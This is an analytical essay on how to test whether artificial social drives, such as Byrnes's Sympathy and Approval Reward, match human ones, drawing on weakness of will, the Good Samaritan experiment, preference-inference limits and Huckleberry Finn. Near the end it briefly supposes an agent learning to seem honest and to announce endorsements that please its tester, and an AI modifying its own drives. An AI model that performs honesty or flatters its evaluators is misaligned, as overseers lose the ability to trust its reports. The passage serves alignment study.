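A tester can learn little about a social drive from a gap between people's judgments and their conduct until she knows how much of the gap the drive caused. The man who hurried past the stranger may have had little sympathy, or he may have had plenty of sympathy but an even stronger wish to be on time. He may also have meant to stop but lacked the self-control, or been in such a rush that he never realized the stranger was unwell. A programmer copying him should use a weak Sympathy Reward if he had little sympathy and a strong one in the other cases.

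### Two accounts of weakness of will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives the traditional definition of the term as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment. A "better judgment" is a judgment about which option is better overall, and it can be mistaken. Socrates denied that anyone continues on one course while believing that a better one is open to them. If he was right, the man must have thought, as he passed the steps, that walking on was best.

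In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain how people can act against their better judgment without contradicting themselves. He distinguished two kinds of practical judgment, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A conditional judgment ranks acts relative to certain considerations. The man judges it best to walk on given his appointment, but best to stop given everything he knows. These judgments are compatible, just as rain can be likely given the clouds but unlikely given the clouds and the forecast together. An unconditional judgment is simply that some act is best, and Davidson equates it with an intention. A rational person bases it on all the considerations, but the man bases it on his appointment alone, so he concludes that walking on is best and walks on.

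Davidson also thinks that reasons are causes, so he has to accept that the reason that moves a person most can differ from the one the person thinks best. The man's wish to be on time moved him more than he thinks it should have. On this account, his lapse is evidence about the relative strength of his desires, but it doesn't show whether his sympathy was unusually weak or his wish to be on time unusually strong.

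Tenenbaum, a philosopher of action, notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that a weak-willed person unconditionally judges the worse act to be best. If they are right, the man's conduct doesn't show what he judged best, even at the moment he acted.

Weakness of will can also make people kinder. In Davidson's example, a man judges it best to stay in bed but gets up to brush his teeth because he feels he ought to. A surgeon on her way to an emergency might judge it best to keep going but stop for the stranger because she can't bear to leave him. Her sympathy would cause her weakness of will. A tester who removed every weak-willed act from the human data would lose some of the acts in which the drive was strongest.

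Richard Holton proposed a different account in 1999. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that he thinks the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions, whatever one judges best. A review of his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a narrower definition, in which weak-willed people unreasonably abandon a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Suppose the man resolved at New Year to stop for anyone in distress, even if he was late. If he drops the resolution because he is late, he is weak-willed in Holton's sense. If he never made the resolution, he isn't, although he may still have acted against his better judgment.

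Holton also claims that temptation often changes people's judgments. As the man reaches the steps, he may sincerely think that his appointment matters more, but by evening he may think the opposite. A tester would find a conflict between his judgment and his conduct by questioning him that evening, but not by questioning him on the steps.

Holton argues that people keep their resolutions through willpower, a separate faculty that stops them from reconsidering. On this view, the man's lapse would be a failure of self-control, and someone with the same drives but more willpower might have stopped. Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and a second-order one that protects the first from temptation. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that the second-order intention is just as vulnerable to temptation. If so, an apparent failure of self-control may just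 be a strong desire.

Byrnes's model has no separate faculty of willpower. An agent built on it would keep a resolution only if keeping it seemed appealing, perhaps because the agent took pride in being reliable. Since Byrnes traces pride to Approval Reward, part of what looks like self-control might come from a social drive. A tester who adjusted for differences in self-control could then remove part of the effect she wanted to measure.

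Ordinary usage doesn't settle which account is right. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments on how people use the phrase. It tentatively concludes that several factors affect whether they apply it, and that neither acting against one's better judgment nor breaking a resolution is enough to define it. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, add that Holton became less sure that he had captured the ordinary meaning. A tester can avoid the dispute by recording both what an agent judges best and what it has resolved to do.

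### The Good Samaritan experiment

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) put students at Princeton Theological Seminary in much the same position as the passer-by. They took the idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to help him.

Each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then left to record it in the building next door. An assistant told some students that they were late and had better hurry, others that the people next door were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

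Darley and Batson analyzed 40 of the 47 students who took part, leaving out four who were suspicious and three whose sessions went wrong. They counted a student as helping if the student stopped or told someone else about the man.

| Degree of hurry | Students who helped | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Intermediate | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| High | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The groups are uneven because the researchers made an error in the random assignment. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but the individual rates are very uncertain. Only one of the ten high-hurry students helped, which gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 45% for that group's helping rate. The interval for the low-hurry group runs from about 24% to 91%. A tester could reasonably expect hurry to make a simulated agent less helpful, but she shouldn't require its helping rate to fall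 to 10%.

The topic of the talk had no significant effect, and several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. But 53% of the students assigned the parable helped, compared with 29% of those assigned the other topic, and with only 40 students, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Darley and Batson conclude only that thinking about norms of helping mattered less than they had expected.

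Hurry also explained about 14% of the variation in whether students helped (a correlation of −0.37), which is less than the table might suggest. Adding the topic of the talk and three measures of religiosity raised this to only about 18%.

### What hurry did to the students

Hurry may have kept the students from recognizing that the man needed help. In interviews afterward, almost all of them mentioned him as possibly in need, but many seem not to have realized this while they were near him. Darley and Batson suggest that hurry had delayed either their interpretation of the scene or the empathy that normally follows. The difference matters for copying the drive, because hurry weakened Sympathy Reward's response only if the students understood the scene but felt nothing, whereas if they hadn't yet interpreted it, the drive had nothing to respond to.

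Other students seemed to have decided not to stop, and they looked aroused and anxious when they arrived. They had apparently felt sympathy, but something outweighed it. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they faced a conflict between helping him and helping the stranger. Stanford SPARQ, a center that summarizes psychological research for practical use, also mentions both competing goals and narrowed attention.

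In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward may have made the students want to please the experimenter. A programmer who saw only that they walked on might strengthen Approval Reward to make an agent more helpful, and find that the agent hurried past strangers even more often.

Not realizing that there was a decision to make is a situational failure, and neither Davidson nor Holton would call a student weak-willed merely for that. The students who decided to keep walking may have been weak-willed, but Darley and Batson didn't ask whether they had thought it best to stop.

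### Three agents that help equally often

A simple model with invented numbers shows how several explanations can fit the same conduct. Suppose an agent's chance of helping a stranger follows the same kind of formula as the choices in Crockett's task:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S + A − C)))

where S is the strength of its sympathy, A is its concern for approval and C is the cost of stopping. In the ordinary situation, with other people watching, C is 1 for each of these agents:

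- Agent 1 has S = 2 and A = 0, so it helps 73% of the time.
- Agent 2 has S = 1.2 and A = 0.8. The total is the same, so it also helps 73% of the time.
- Agent 3 has S = 3 and A = 0, which would make it help 88% of the time. But it acts on its drive only 83% of the time and otherwise walks on, so it helps 73% of the time (0.88 × 0.83).

A tester who watched only this situation could not tell that agent 3 has two and a half times as much sympathy as agent 2. She could learn more by varying the audience and the cost.

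| Situation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, C = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Unobserved, if concern for approval vanishes | 73% | 55% | 73% |
| Unobserved, if private pride preserves half of it | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| Watched, C = 0 | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Watched, C = 3 | 27% | 27% | 42% |

Agent 2 becomes less helpful when nobody is watching. Agent 3 sometimes walks on even when it has nothing to lose by stopping, but its strong sympathy makes it the most helpful when it has a lot to lose. The tester would need about 260 trials with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 88% and 79%. This is easy in a simulation, but a person would become suspicious after meeting a second or third slumped stranger.

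The tester's conclusions also depend on her assumptions about lapses. In the table, agent 3 lapses equally often in every situation. If it instead lapses only when it has somewhere else to be, it will help 95% of the time when it has nowhere else to be, and a tester looking for an agent that often walks on for no reason will not suspect it.

Assumptions about pride also matter, because Byrnes thinks pride can guide conduct in private. Suppose a fourth agent has S = 1.6 and A = 0.4, and its concern for approval vanishes when it is alone. It helps 73% of the time when watched and 65% when unobserved. Agent 2 would behave identically if pride preserved half of its concern for approval in private. Changing the cost would not distinguish the two agents, because S + A is 2 in public and 1.6 in private for both. The tester would have to know how much of each agent's concern for approval persists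 in private before she could say how much sympathy it has.

The model also leaves open how hurry affected the seminary students. Hurry could have lowered the helping rate from 63% to 10% by reducing S + A − C by about 2.7, either through a higher cost of stopping or through less sympathy. Or it could have left both unchanged and made students only 16% as likely to recognize that the man needed help, since 16% of 63% is 10%.

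### Why more behavior is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even unlimited observation of behavior cannot determine what an agent wants. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents its wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into conduct and includes all its biases and errors. Together they produce a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in every possible situation:

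p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's policy π perfectly still can't work out its reward function R, because for any reward function there is some planner that yields π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

For example, each of these stories fits everything the passer-by does:

- He wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- He always wants to do exactly what he is doing, and he never makes a mistake.
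- He always wants to do the opposite of what he is doing, and he always makes a mistake.
- He wants to help strangers, but hurry sometimes gets in the way.

Most people would choose the last story and might defend it with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this defense by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the reward function and the planner. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the first three stories contain little more than that. For instance, a programmer could write the second by giving the man a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else, then having him choose the action with the highest reward. In any reasonable programming language, such stories are therefore close to the shortest possible explanations.

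The sensible story probably takes a longer program, because it also has to specify how much each bias affects the man in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing the sensible story adds very little to the program's length. In the reversed story, the man wants strangers to suffer but is so bad at getting what he wants that he usually helps them, except when he is in a hurry. Simplicity therefore can't be used to tell whether the man is kind and sometimes fails to act on it, or cruel and usually fails to.

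People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" because they can't be derived from observation alone. Some vary between cultures. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. A tester who relied on her own sense of what counts as a lapse might therefore build some of her culture's assumptions into the drive.

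The result also bears on tests of artificial drives, although Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss them. In such a test, R would be the innate reward function, and the planner would be everything between the drives and adult conduct, including the learning algorithm and the agent's upbringing. Two agents could behave as people do in every situation and still have different drives, if differences in their planners compensated.

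But the tester doesn't have to consider every conceivable planner. She would be working with a learner that resembles the human brain, and if the resemblance is close, she can keep the learner fixed and vary only the drives. This rules out planners that ignore the reward function or always do the opposite of what it favors. Some ambiguity remains, since agents 1 and 2 behave identically in public. The test also becomes less reliable as the resemblance weakens. For example, if the artificial learner notices strangers more reliably than people do, the tester might weaken its Sympathy Reward to bring its rate of helping down to the human one.

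### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how an agent's internal workings can reveal what it wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only four tens could beat it, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. Her algorithm can show which motive she has, even though the call can't. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below 50%, she wants him to win.

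A tester could similarly record a simulated agent's Sympathy Reward signal as the agent hurries past the stranger. A strong unpleasant signal would mean that something outweighed the agent's sympathy. If there were no signal, the tester could check whether the agent had recognized the stranger's distress. If it had, hurry had weakened the drive's response, and if it hadn't, hurry had affected what the agent noticed.

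Reading an algorithm helps only if the observer knows what its parts represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and neurons have no labels. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says a detailed model of human emotions might be possible with a complete human connectome (a map of the brain's wiring) and a great deal of work to interpret it. Less complete knowledge could still help. If neuroscientists found the human circuit for Sympathy Reward and could measure its activity, they could check whether it responded when people hurried past someone in distress.

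Experiments can supply other assumptions without any knowledge of the brain. A researcher could test whether hurried people overlook strangers by telling half of them that a sick man is on the steps. If those people helped as often as people with time to spare, hurry had mainly affected what they noticed. She could test for conflict by keeping the deadline but making sure nobody was waiting, for example by having a machine record the talks. She could test whether hurry weakens sympathy itself by allowing only a few seconds for each choice in Crockett's task, where people traded money against another person's pain. If hurried participants still read every option correctly but gave up less money to prevent the shocks, their sympathy had probably weakened.

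Tasks that involve nobody else could help the tester measure lapses. If agent 3 is generally inattentive, it should also ignore free food about 17% of the time. She could then divide its rate of helping by 0.83 to estimate how often it would help if it never lapsed. She could test the role of self-control by asking some agents to resolve in advance to stop for strangers. If the resolution made them more helpful while their sympathy signal stayed the same, their earlier failures would not have come from weak sympathy alone.

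Differences between people are another source of evidence, and Byrnes plans a personality study that would draw on the large literature about them. He hopes to find out which differences in drives lead some people to make the world better and others to make it worse, so that programmers can copy the better motives. He thinks that culture matters but that genes do much to determine adult motivation. The personality literature also partly substitutes for the wiring map that neuroscientists don't have.

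A drive that varies between people should affect many kinds of conduct at once. If people differ mainly in sympathy, those who help more in public should also help more in private. If they differ mainly in concern for approval, and that concern mostly fades in private, they should differ much less when nobody is watching. If they differ in how often they lapse, some should fail to help even when helping requires no sacrifice, and the same people should also neglect tasks that don't involve others. These patterns are predictions from the model above, and Byrnes has not yet done the study.

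Past research gives some reason for doubt. Darley and Batson note that earlier studies of emergencies found no link between helping and traits such as Machiavellianism or social responsibility. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found in 1928 that people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in another. But a single act is an unreliable measure of a person, so Byrnes would need records of the same people in many situations. Heredity alone won't identify the drives, because genes can also affect attention and self-control.

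Personality may show more clearly in how people help than in whether they do. None of the measures of religiosity predicted which seminary students would help, but one was related to the kind of help they gave. Students who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning tended to offer tentative help and accept the man's assurance that he would be fine. Those who scored low on this measure were more likely to persist until he had asked them several times to leave, and some insisted on taking him for coffee or telling him about Christ. Only 16 students helped, so the link may be due to chance. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to stop almost instantly, but take long enough deciding how to help for personality to have an effect. If they are right, a tester who recorded only whether an agent stopped would miss some of the best evidence about its drives.

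## Whether reflective endorsement is itself a product of social drives

Behavior depends on hurry, attention and self-control as well as on drives, so a researcher might ask the person to separate their effects. The man who hurried past the stranger can look back, decide that he should have stopped, and blame his appointment. But his verdict is an independent check on his drives only if it doesn't come from them, and Byrnes thinks that most of it comes from one of them, Approval Reward.

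### From a cousin's laugh to a self-image

Suppose a boy tells a joke and the older cousin he admires laughs. Approval Reward makes the moment pleasant. Since the drive also responds to imagined approval, the boy can later picture his cousin laughing at tomorrow's joke and feel a fainter version of the same pleasure. This takes no effort and works at once, so he does it often. Byrnes speculates that some adults may do something like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

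The boy then comes to associate imagined approval with his picture of himself. Byrnes contrasts feeling a pain in one's knee with thinking of oneself as a person with an injured knee. The second involves seeing oneself roughly as someone else would. Such thoughts therefore tend to bring to mind other people's opinions, and they feel good or bad largely depending on what the people one admires would think, with pride being the good feeling.

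The same thing happens when people think about their own desires. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, she will regard walking as what she really wants and reading as a habit she fails to resist. With bookish friends, she would see the two the other way around. She will also use her willpower to pursue the desire she is proud of, and would strengthen that desire with a drug or therapy if she could.

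In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes compares people with an agent that lacks Approval Reward. Such an agent wants to have a desire mainly because having the desire helps to satisfy it, so the desires it wants to have are the ones it already has. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep that desire, because otherwise it would stop working on the cure.

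The human reward function responds to what a person is thinking, so wanting something can feel good or bad in itself, whether or not the person gets it. A woman can therefore want candy and wish she didn't want it. Byrnes concludes that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read minds. He says endorsement mostly, but not always, comes from this.

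### Bob and the wine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what determines which virtues someone takes pride in. He describes two routes, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum, and illustrates them with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends and favorite celebrities think wine connoisseurs are wonderful. His friends are pleased when he talks about wine, and he finds their pleasure rewarding. Soon he can picture their approval while he studies a wine list alone, and his knowledge of wine becomes part of how he sees himself.

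In the "desire-first" route, Bob already loves wine. When he comes across someone else who is enthusiastic about it, perhaps a character in a film, he gets excited, and that excitement blends into admiration for the person. Since Bob now admires wine lovers, Approval Reward makes him proud to be one.

Byrnes also suspects a more direct link, in which Bob's delight in wine carries over into his sense of how other people feel about him when he talks about it. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes. His example was an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video game and beams even after Byrnes says he doesn't care about it. Byrnes now leans toward some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts that requires no false belief. The distinction matters for AI because a very intelligent agent would soon correct a false belief and might then lose the pride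 that depended on it. He calls himself "still quite uncertain" about the cross-talk and "a bit hazy" about parts of the desire-first route.

If Bob's pride were entirely person-first, he would endorse whatever his circle admired. Desire-first pride can start from a motive that has nothing to do with other people. Byrnes traces his own pride in honesty to a dislike of feeling confused, and he would like to build an AI whose honesty develops the same way. He thinks pride in compassion may also be partly desire-first, because everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and so people come to admire compassion and want to see it in themselves.

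This gives endorsement some independence from local opinion, but not from social drives, because both routes depend on Approval Reward. Without Approval Reward, Bob would enjoy his wine and have little reason to care whether he was the sort of person who enjoys wine.

### Evidence from introspection and anecdotes

Byrnes relies heavily on introspection. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. He infers that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, although the worry looks like ordinary fear of disapproval. He has the same worry when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, even when he knows they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he is right.

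He also observes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't affect their reputation. These observations suggest that pride is more than a strategy for gaining status, but they don't show that it grew out of a drive for approval.

People in whom the drive is weak would provide better evidence. Byrnes thinks many sociopaths have a weak drive, and in the comments under *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* he cites one who describes herself as not really having a sense of self. A commenter had heard that people lose their sense of self after long isolation, which Byrnes finds plausible because they would gradually stop imagining how they look to others. Both reports fit his account, but the first is one person's self-description and the second is hearsay. The post also gives reason for caution about his current view, because it sets out an earlier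 theory that he withdrew in May 2026. In that theory, self-esteem is the value a person's brain attaches to the idea of themselves, and friends' opinions influence that value.

In something close to an experiment, one reader of *6 reasons* reported deliberately replacing the vague figure whose approval they imagined with a fictional type of their own choosing. Afterward they felt proud of doing things for selfish benefit, which had almost never happened before. Byrnes's account would predict this, but the reader had just read that account and was interpreting their past in its terms. They also reported being almost unmoved by the deaths of loved ones since the change, so more than pride may have changed.

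Another commenter complained that Approval Reward is too flexible a concept. Byrnes uses it to explain why people save for a car, saying that they feel proud each time they put money aside, and the commenter could not tell what it predicts that other explanations don't. The complaint is strongest for people who defy everyone around them. Byrnes thinks they almost always get their norms from somewhere else, such as a film character or a historical figure. If the source can be any admired figure, including dead and fictional ones, it is hard to imagine a dissenter who would be evidence against this explanation.

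Trust in their idols' judgment could also explain why people tend to endorse what their idols approve of. A woman who stops eating meat after an admired friend does may be enjoying the friend's imagined approval, or she may think her friend is sensible and has probably noticed something she missed. She would agree with her friend in either case, but her endorsement is a product of a social drive only if the approval explains it.

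### What endorsement can and cannot test

If Byrnes is right, endorsement is one of the outputs that a correct copy of the human drives should produce. A tester could check this by raising two agents that differ only in whether they have Approval Reward. The agent with Approval Reward should sometimes wish it lacked a desire it has, as people do. Byrnes expects reflection to change that agent's behavior, perhaps a great deal, because the desires it endorses would work against its urges. He expects reflection to make the agent without Approval Reward better at getting what it already wants, and to change little else.

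The tester could also replace the people an agent admires and see whether it becomes proud of different things. The change might be slow, because Byrnes thinks endorsed desires affect whom a person admires, which makes those desires somewhat harder to change. To test for the desire-first route, she could give an agent an innate love of solving puzzles and raise it among people who have no interest in them. The agent should still become somewhat proud of its puzzle-solving.

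These checks are worth making because a capable AI would probably have more ways to modify itself than a person. An agent that helps strangers but wishes it were tougher might make itself tougher, and no one could predict the change from a record of its past conduct.

But if changing a drive changes what the agent endorses, endorsement can't be a neutral judge of how strong the drive should be. A toy model with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose an agent considers whether to stand by stopping for a stranger when it is late, and its endorsement is

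E = S + A × v

where S is the strength of its sympathy, A is the strength of its Approval Reward, and v runs from −1, if the people it admires would think stopping was foolish, to +1, if they would applaud. The agent endorses stopping if E is positive and endorses hurrying past if E is negative.

| Agent | S | A | v | E | Endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sympathy, admires punctual people | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | Hurrying past |
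| Strong sympathy, same idols | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 | Stopping |
| Weak sympathy, weak Approval Reward, same idols | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | Stopping |
| Weak sympathy, admires kind people | 1 | 2 | +1 | +3 | Stopping |

If each agent does what it endorses, each will later approve of its conduct. A tester who asked only whether an agent approved of its conduct would pass all four, including the one that left the stranger on the steps.

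Comparing the agents with human endorsements avoids this problem, because the human answers stay the same when the tester adjusts the agent. A match is then evidence of a faithful copy, but not that the human setting is a good one, since the people who answered were also judging with their own drives and picturing their own idols. The tester should also make sure the agent doesn't admire her. Byrnes thinks an agent seeking a particular person's approval would more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest. Such an agent could likewise learn to announce whichever endorsements please the tester.

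### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) describes a case in which endorsement seems to go badly wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim expects to be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He has been taught to see this as stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't do it and tells them the man is white.

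Huck thinks he was weak not to turn Jim in, but he would have felt just as bad if he had, so he resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong. He does not decide that slavery is wrong. Bennett takes this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means fellow-feeling of every sort. Huck has arguments for turning Jim in and only feelings against it, and he acts on the feelings.

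His other main case is Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who followed his bad morality over his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals in October 1943, Himmler acknowledged that it was hard to stand among hundreds of corpses, and he praised his men for enduring this while remaining decent. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy for the victims and believed it was his duty to overcome it.

Byrnes doesn't discuss either case, but his model fits both well. Sympathy Reward makes it painful for Huck to think of Jim in chains. When Huck thinks of himself as a boy who helps slaves escape, he also thinks of how the people he grew up among would see him, and he feels ashamed. He therefore experiences his sympathy as an urge and his loyalty to slaveholders as what he ought to want. In his speech, Himmler praised his generals for suppressing their pity, which is a way of making them proud of doing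 so. A tester who took either Huck's or Himmler's endorsements as her target would have weakened Sympathy Reward.

Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother, for example, may have to hand her frightened child to the doctor even though the child is clinging to her. He thinks people need principles partly because feelings are unreliable, but that they should revise principles that repeatedly conflict with their sympathies.

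Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit, arguing in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that he deserves moral praise because he responds to the right reasons without recognizing them as reasons. During the journey he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and even apologized to him, and he has come to see Jim as a person, but he hasn't revised the moral beliefs he professes. Arpaly makes a similar point outside morality with Emily, a chemistry graduate student who is convinced that she should finish her degree. Emily grows restless and unhappy for what are in fact good reasons to leave, then quits on impulse and calls herself irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally than she would have by following her best judgment.

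If Arpaly is right, people's conduct can show something that their endorsements do not, so even a tester who cares mainly about good conduct has a reason to keep behavior data.

Defenders of the endorsement standard can reply that Huck is a boy who decided in a hurry and had never questioned what adults told him. In their view, he would surely be glad that he protected Jim if he thought it through, so the case counts only against hasty judgment.

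The novel gives some reason to doubt this. In a later chapter Huck does stop to think. He writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim standing watch in his place so he could sleep, and calling him his best friend. He tears up the letter and decides he will go to hell. The extra reflection brings his sympathy back and changes what he does, but it doesn't change his verdict that helping Jim is wicked.

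More facts about Jim would not be enough to change Huck's mind, since Huck already knows Jim better than anyone. He would have to question whether one person can own another. He might do this if he met people he admired who thought slavery was evil, but that would still be Byrnes's person-first route, with better people to admire. The case shows that sincere endorsement, even after some thought, can be worse than the conduct it condemns. Whether it also counts against full reflection depends on whether Huck could have reached the right answer without new people to admire.

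### Whether reflection can correct any drive

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. A cat that wants a bird chases it, but a person can examine a strong desire and decline to act on it, and needs a reason to decide whether or not to act.

Korsgaard thinks these reasons come from "practical identities", descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a mother, a teacher or a friend. This is close to Byrnes's idea that people endorse the desires that suit their self-image. But Korsgaard also asks whether the self-image can survive reflection. Someone can give up being a teacher, but to act at all she needs reasons, and so some identity that supplies them. Korsgaard argues that she must therefore value herself simply as a human being, a creature that needs reasons,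 and that this commits her to valuing humanity in other people. On this view, Huck stopped reflecting too early. If he had kept asking why Miss Watson's property claims gave him a reason, he would have found that Jim's humanity gave him a better one.

The step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's is the most disputed part of the argument. In the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor and reflectively endorses it, even when it requires cruelty. Korsgaard replies that the code binds him in a way, but he would have to abandon it if he followed his reflection to the end.

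Her view allows reflection to have biological causes. A girl might learn arithmetic only because she wants her teacher to smile at her, but if she calculates correctly, she will get 56 for seven times eight whichever teacher she wants to please. Byrnes could be right about why people bother to reflect and still be wrong that their conclusions mostly follow what their idols approve of. Whether moral reflection is like arithmetic in this way is the point at issue, and it is partly an empirical question.

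A tester could investigate this by raising agents with the same learning algorithm but different strengths of Sympathy Reward, some among people who prize kindness and others among people who prize toughness. She would give them all the same facts and arguments and plenty of time to revise choices like those in Crockett's task, where people traded money against shocks. Suppose that, before reflecting, agents with weak, medium and strong sympathy price a stranger's pain at 0.5, 1 and 2 times their own. If they endorse about the same ratios afterward, or if the ratios move toward what their idols prefer, that would support Byrnes. If the ratios converge regardless of the agents' drives and idols, that would support the claim that reflection can correct a drive.

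The agents' idols have to vary, because agents that all admired the same people might agree for that reason alone. Byrnes would also have to say in advance whose approval each agent is likely to imagine, so that he could not find a suitable idol afterward. Korsgaard's defenders would have to say in advance how much reflection is enough. Otherwise they could dismiss every agent that failed to converge as one that had not finished thinking.

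The strongest test of Byrnes's account would be an agent with no social drives. He expects reflection to make such an agent better at pursuing its own ends. If, after long reflection, it began to give up things it wanted in order to spare a stranger pain, in secret and with nothing to gain, that would be strong evidence against his account.

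## Copying human drives or improving on them: which standard each test needs

A tester who finds out what people endorse on reflection still has to decide whether her agent should share their mistakes. It should if she wants a faithful copy of the human drives, but not if she wants an agent that treats strangers well.

Copying human drives and improving on them need separate tests. A fidelity test checks whether an artificial drive works like the human one, and an acceptance test checks whether the resulting agent behaves as its designers want. Suppose a woman is delighted to hear that the boss who bullied her for years has lost his job. An agent with a perfect copy of human spite would be delighted too. It would pass the fidelity test, but few designers would want to release it. An agent that stopped to help every stranger, however late it was running, would fail the fidelity test because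 people don't do that, but its designers might be very pleased with it.

Some of the dispute over behavior, judgment and endorsement comes from confusing whether an agent copies human drives with whether it behaves well. People often walk past strangers in distress. That is a reason to reject an agent that does the same, but it is no reason to doubt that people's conduct reflects their drives. Judgments that match people's are weak evidence that an agent has copied their drives, though they can still show a designer which norms it has learned. A faithful copy of Huckleberry Finn would believe it was wicked to help Jim escape, but no designer should treat that belief as a standard of good conduct.

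Two testers who both want a faithful copy can still disagree about whether a lapse is part of the drive, and two designers can disagree about how much an agent should sacrifice for a stranger.

### The drives Byrnes would leave out

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts. The same drives might work differently in an AI whose body and upbringing differ from a human's, and he thinks the instincts "leave something to be desired". He doesn't want an AI with teenage angst, bloodlust or a hunger for status.

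He would leave out two drives in particular. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies. He thinks both come from the same circuit as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, so a programmer would have to change how that circuit works.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the circuit combines another person's apparent feelings with the scale from enemy to friend and the importance of the encounter. Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple version would be

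R = f × a × p

where R is the reward, p is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is the importance of the encounter. If a friend (f = 0.5) is in pain (p = −3) during an important encounter (a = 2), the reward is −3, which is unpleasant. If an enemy (f = −0.5) is in the same pain, the reward is +3, which is spite.

Byrnes suggests the obvious change, which is to keep f positive for everyone. With a minimum of 0.1, the enemy's pain would give a reward of −0.6, so the agent would feel a little sympathy even for the bullying boss. Byrnes isn't worried that an agent without spite would let bullies do as they please, because it could fight them out of sympathy for their victims.

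He is more worried about a side effect. In his theory, the signal for another person's feelings comes from a predictor that learned from one's own feelings. When a boy who once burned his hand sees his sister touch the stove, the sight triggers a predictor that his own burn helped train. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", which is fast and involuntary and contributes to schadenfreude as well as kinder reactions.

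Byrnes thinks that leaving out any major human emotion could disturb these simulations. He gives no example, but an agent that had never enjoyed an enemy's misfortune might not recognize that enjoyment in a bully. He suggests that an AI may therefore need a trace of spite, or may need spite only during training. Alternatively, programmers could find the AI's learned concepts of human emotions and label them, so that the AI could recognize an emotion without having to feel it.

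A tester could investigate this worry with two simulated agents that differ only in whether f can be negative. She would first check that the spiteful agent treats friends and enemies as people do. Then she would compare how much each agent gives up to spare a friend pain. If the spite-free agent gives up just as much, removing spite probably left its sympathy intact, at least for that task. If she removed spite before comparing any agent with people, she couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from the removal or from a bad copy of sympathy. A faithful copy is therefore useful even if nobody would want to release it.

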